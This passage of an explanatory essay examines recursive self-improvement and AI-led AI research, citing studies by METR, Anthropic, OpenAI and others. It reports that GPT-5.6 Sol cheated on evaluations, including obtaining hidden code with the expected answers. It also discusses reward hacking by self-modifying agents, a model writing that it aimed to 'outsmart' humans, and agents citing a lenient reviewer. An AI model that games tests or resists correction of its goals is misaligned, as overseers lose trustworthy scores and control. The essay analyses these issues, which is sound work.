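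Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6 per cent of the prompts it drafted, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6 per cent. A model that accepts nearly everything it writes cannot detect when it has stopped improving. Stopping early does not prove good judgment, however, because better prompts may remain to be found.

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared self-set and human-set goals more directly. They gave Qwen3.8-27B a very simple scaffold and up to 30 hours to improve itself. The system could rewrite the scaffold, train the model or both, and each new version then continued the work. In one setting, the system chose what to improve. In another, people named a broad ability, such as reasoning or the use of knowledge. In the third, people named a particular test and let the system see its scores on that test. A separate program, which the system could not edit, ran the final tests.

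| Final test | At the start | System chose the direction | People named the ability | People named the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12.4% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 82.0% | 77.2% | 88.0% | 65.6% |

When the system chose its own direction, it also raised its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 65.2 to 73.2 per cent, so it can make some progress without a target set by people. But it got worse at computer tasks and facts. When it was given a named test as its target, it got its best results in mathematics and computer tasks but by far its worst in facts, so a precise target did not always help.

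Many of these differences are small. AIME has 30 problems and each system tried them three times, so the rise from 53.3 to 56.7 per cent represents three more correct answers out of 90. The result for each setting also comes from very few runs. The changes in factual knowledge are larger. When people told the system to improve its use of knowledge, its SimpleQA score rose from 82 to 85 and then 88 per cent, but its score on the science questions fell from 65.2 to 53.0 per cent. It had instructions to preserve its other abilities, but it never saw the science scores.

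### When the test itself is faulty

A system can also appear to make progress by exploiting its test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the tasks did not allow, and in one case it obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

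| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts were the same. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and it considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research.

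In a self-improving system, the rule for scoring cheating affects later versions of the system as well as the published figure. If the system counted cheating as success and used the score to choose its next version, it would favour versions that cheated well. Agents that modify themselves can also hack their rewards this way, because a process that selects changes only by score will keep any change that raises it.

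### Who should set the goals?

The main argument for letting a system set its own goals is that goals set by people will eventually teach it too little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a system more intelligent than people might learn little from tasks they write. The performance of AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world, levelled off partly because its range of tasks was limited. But this argument applies mostly to practice tasks, not to the overall aim. People can set an aim without knowing how to reach it, as in Schaul's Riemann example, and the system can set itself easier problems along the way. An aim set by people does not limit the system to human ability as long as there is some way to test whether it has succeeded.

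The opposing view, that human-set goals with sound tests are enough, depends heavily on the tests being sound. People designed METR's tasks, and the model still found ways around them. Where a program can check the answers reliably, the evidence so far supports this view. Absolute Zero wrote its own exercises, but people had set its overall aim and used Python to check its work. No one has shown that either human-set or self-set goals can sustain improvement indefinitely.

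Human control of the aims and tests is also safer. Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent left entirely to itself might get stuck in a loop that improves nothing, or move away from what people value. They favour shared control, for example with people setting the aims and limits and the agent managing its own learning within them. People also need to be able to correct an aim they chose badly, which could be harder if the system tries to preserve its goals. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their method still needs oversight after a Llama model wrote during training, without being asked, that its aim was to "outsmart" both machines and "less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence that the model had a lasting goal.

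Sharing control in this way requires two sets of tests. The agent has to see its scores on one set, or it will not notice a drop like the one on the science questions. The other set has to stay hidden so that people can tell whether the agent has learned a skill or only how to pass the tests. Both sets will cover only what people think to measure. An agent that also pursued some goals of its own might discover useful abilities that nobody had thought to test, and people could then write tests for them.

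## What AI research by AI shows about the missing abilities

AI companies already divide their research much this way. People set the aims and judge the results, while language models write much of the code, run experiments and choose many of the steps in between. The models have learned from much published research, they can program, and their work goes into the models that will replace them. If they still lack an ability they need to improve themselves, the companies' own research is probably the best place to find out which one.

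### How much of the work Claude does

Building a leading model takes engineering and research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineering covers writing the code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next.

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that its model Claude writes. As of May 2026, this was more than 80 per cent, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The share is measured in lines, and Anthropic considers it conservative because other software generated some of the remaining lines. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, since one difficult line can take longer to get right than a thousand routine ones. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024,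 but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure the work more directly. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic listed 378 kinds of task involved in making its models, such as designing an experiment or fixing a broken training run, and rated each month how much of the work Claude did. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

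Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5. When Claude leads a task, a person still makes the request and approves the result, so Claude could lead every task on the list while people made all the decisions about what to build.

Claude also did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. When Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of staff, they matched exactly 59 per cent of the time and were within one level 97 per cent of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35 per cent of the time. This suggests that Claude did not greatly overrate itself, but also that the levels are vague. Agreement within one level doesn't help much here, because "collaborates" and "leads" are only one level apart. The steady rise from 1 per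 cent in March to 14 per cent in June and 26 per cent in August is better evidence than any single month's figure, if Claude applied the same standard throughout.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reported similar progress in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

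By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, but not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the figure as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

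People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, very little of it was high-level planning. That may be partly because researchers choose not to delegate planning, so the agents might be better at it than their output shows.

Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Suppose an agent has an 11 per cent chance of needing help in each hour's worth of work. It would finish about half of its six-hour tasks without help, but only about one in 100 of its forty-hour tasks. Real interventions are less regular than this, and researchers may sometimes step in when they don't have to. Still, an agent that needs help on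 about half of its shorter tasks can need it on almost all of its much longer ones.

### When nobody supplies the score

AI systems do best at research when someone has already defined how to measure success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they are weak evidence of how much faster a real training run would be.

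Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the harder problem of finding out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80, a method that reached 75 would recover three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

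The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Although the agents came close to the highest possible score, they did not fully achieve what it was meant to measure, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research tasks without a score. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question but not the findings. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and access to the web. The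 researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold, but the agents solved every other technical problem they met. The researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

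Both agents gave up too early on their more ambitious ideas. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged this conclusion. But they had days left to start again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

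| Task | What counted as success | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Less running time, with the same checks passed | Automatic tests | 52 times faster |
| Supervising a stronger model | Share of a fixed gap recovered | Scoring rules written by people | 97%, against 23% for two researchers |
| Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions | The user's task done without corrections | Claude | 76% |
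| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | The researcher's request fulfilled | An AI classifier | Over half of successes needed intervention |
| Kirgis and colleagues' research questions | A paper good enough for a leading conference | The original authors | 2/6 and 1/6 |

Results generally get worse as success becomes harder to define. "Open-ended" also means different things in different rows. In one of Anthropic's open-ended sessions, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. The cause was unknown, but it was easy to tell when the crashes stopped. A researcher deciding whether a question has a satisfactory answer has no such clear sign of success.

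The table is not a controlled comparison, though. The tasks also differ in length and in the models that attempted them, and only the last row has independent human judges. The original authors might have judged the coding sessions more harshly than Claude did.

Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in their study. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the model or scaffold was at fault, the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, and the team judged that it still made no new contribution. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its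 ability to do advanced AI research.

### Research judgement

Many researchers call the missing ability judgement or "taste". Anthropic uses the term for picking problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. These are separate skills, and the evidence for each is different.

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were bad at deciding which results to trust, and abandoned promising ideas after weak tests. They were also bad at recognising dead ends. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and although their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, they added caveats or narrowed their claims each time instead of starting again. The experiment did not test whether they could choose an important problem, because people had chosen the problem for them.

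Some of the agents' failures may have had more to do with memory, and so with continual learning, than with judgement. The agents exceeded the page limit and forgot rules about how long to explore, although they had acknowledged those rules early on. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on one idea.

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement in its researchers' daily work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the person's step was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

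Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so these numbers do not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers make a strong choice four times out of five, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 per cent would beat them about 29 per cent of the time.

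The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more interesting, but with 129 moments each figure could be off by eight or nine points by chance. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that someone has already chosen.

It is unclear whether training can teach the missing abilities. Anthropic suggests that models may become good at taste, as they did at explaining jokes, but allows that more data and computing power may never produce the judgement of a great researcher. One difficulty is getting feedback. A program can be tested in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research problem was a good choice, and nobody learns what would have happened with a different one.

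AI reviewers could provide faster feedback. In the NeurIPS experiment, they found many of the same faults as the human experts, which suggests that models can recognise poor research better than they can avoid producing it. A system could then learn from the reviews, much as models can learn from their own filtered answers. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so a program that rejected everything would have done as well. They also listed the most serious faults alongside many trivial ones, and the agents treated all the faults alike. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Training against a reviewer like that would probably teach a system to get favourable reviews from it.

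Having more agents may not help, because agents with the same weaknesses are unlikely to correct one another. Hall thought unlimited improvement would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists. Anthropic had enough agents for a community in August, when about 30,000 were working at once on its main internal platform. But in the NeurIPS experiment, two models from different companies made many of the same mistakes.

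The experiment also included a small attempt at improving the system itself. After the first trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the records of what had gone wrong and asked it to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine could discard edits like these because it had a test score for every version. Fable 5 had no such score, so it had to judge for itself what had gone wrong. But this was only one attempt, and Fable 5 was the model whose research abilities Anthropic had limited.

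### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That part now takes eight days, but the other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster.

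| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that part goes 10 times faster | Overall gain if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The part that did not speed up now takes 20 of the 28 days, or 71 per cent of the project. Making AI's part another ten times faster would cut the total only to 20.8 days, while halving the other part's 20 days would cut it to 18. Once AI does most of the work quickly, a small improvement in the remaining work can save more time than a large improvement in what AI already does well.

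The share in this formula is a share of time, so the 80 per cent of code that Claude writes cannot be used in it directly. Besides judgement, the remaining part includes reviewing code and running experiments. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, because an experiment that a model writes in a minute may still take a week to run.

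Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but cheap experiments might replace some of the judgement. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of a model's. The model then needs ten times as many experiments per success. Its poorer judgement hardly matters if the experiments are small and a program can score them, but if each one is a $1 million training run, every success costs $45 million more than the researcher's.

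Anthropic leans towards the view that taste matters less than people think. It argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also says that Claude, even without good taste, could let each researcher direct far more work. This is plausible for routine improvements, but the companies' progress would then depend on the kind of research that models already do well. Nobody has measured how much of AI research is of that kind, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

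### Is the loop speeding up?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

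Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it, but since October 2025 they had gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but considered this estimate very uncertain.

A doubling is much less than Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people had answered with little thought, and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Bottlenecks could explain part of the difference. If AI made 46 per cent of the work ten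 times faster and did not speed up the rest, the company would work about 1.7 times as fast. That is roughly the speed-up from AI alone that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, derived from METR's estimates.

Better models are helping people build better models sooner, which is recursive self-improvement in a broad sense. This does not show that the process could continue without people. Globaia reports METR's view that AI cannot yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

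Even the doubling is open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may miss the weaknesses seen in the NeurIPS experiment. Kirgis and colleagues cite an economic report in which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarly between "narrow" and "broad" capabilities and call for more data on how AI compares with human researchers. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That could be the better estimate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up.

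Few outsiders can check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

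Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have risen quickly, and people who think a self-sustaining loop is near cite this rise. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later, the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR gave 1.9. The first figure was only a lower bound, and METR's was higher than the Haiku figure mainly because it included newer, unreleased models, so the rise does not show that research sped up by that much in six weeks.

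METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This supports the case for further acceleration, but METR had little confidence in the conclusion and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. After reading METR's report, all six forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and matches the research taste of its best people. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a pace as fast as the one METR found. They changed their forecasts a great deal because of one report about one company, and they call their analysis highly preliminary.

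A single doubling in the rate of progress cannot show whether each gain speeds up the next. Suppose a company made six months of progress in one half-year and 12 months of progress in the next. If better tools had given it a one-time boost, it might keep making 12 months of progress every half-year. If each gain sped up the next, it might make 18 months of progress in the following half-year and 27 in the one after. The first two figures are the same in both cases. The publication Scheme makes this point about METR's report, according to Globaia. It suggests that the jump may have come from one bigger training run, in which case the real speed-up might be only 1.2 to 1.5 times. METR's finding about computing power is evidence against that explanation, but not against a one-time boost from better tools.

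The bottleneck arithmetic is a reason to expect a one-time boost if judgement stays with people. As long as 20 per cent of the original work remains at human speed, the whole can become at most five times faster, however good models become at the other 80 per cent. The pace would rise towards that limit and then level off. To keep accelerating, the company would have to keep shrinking the 20 per cent, either by teaching models to choose problems and judge results or by finding research methods that need less of both.
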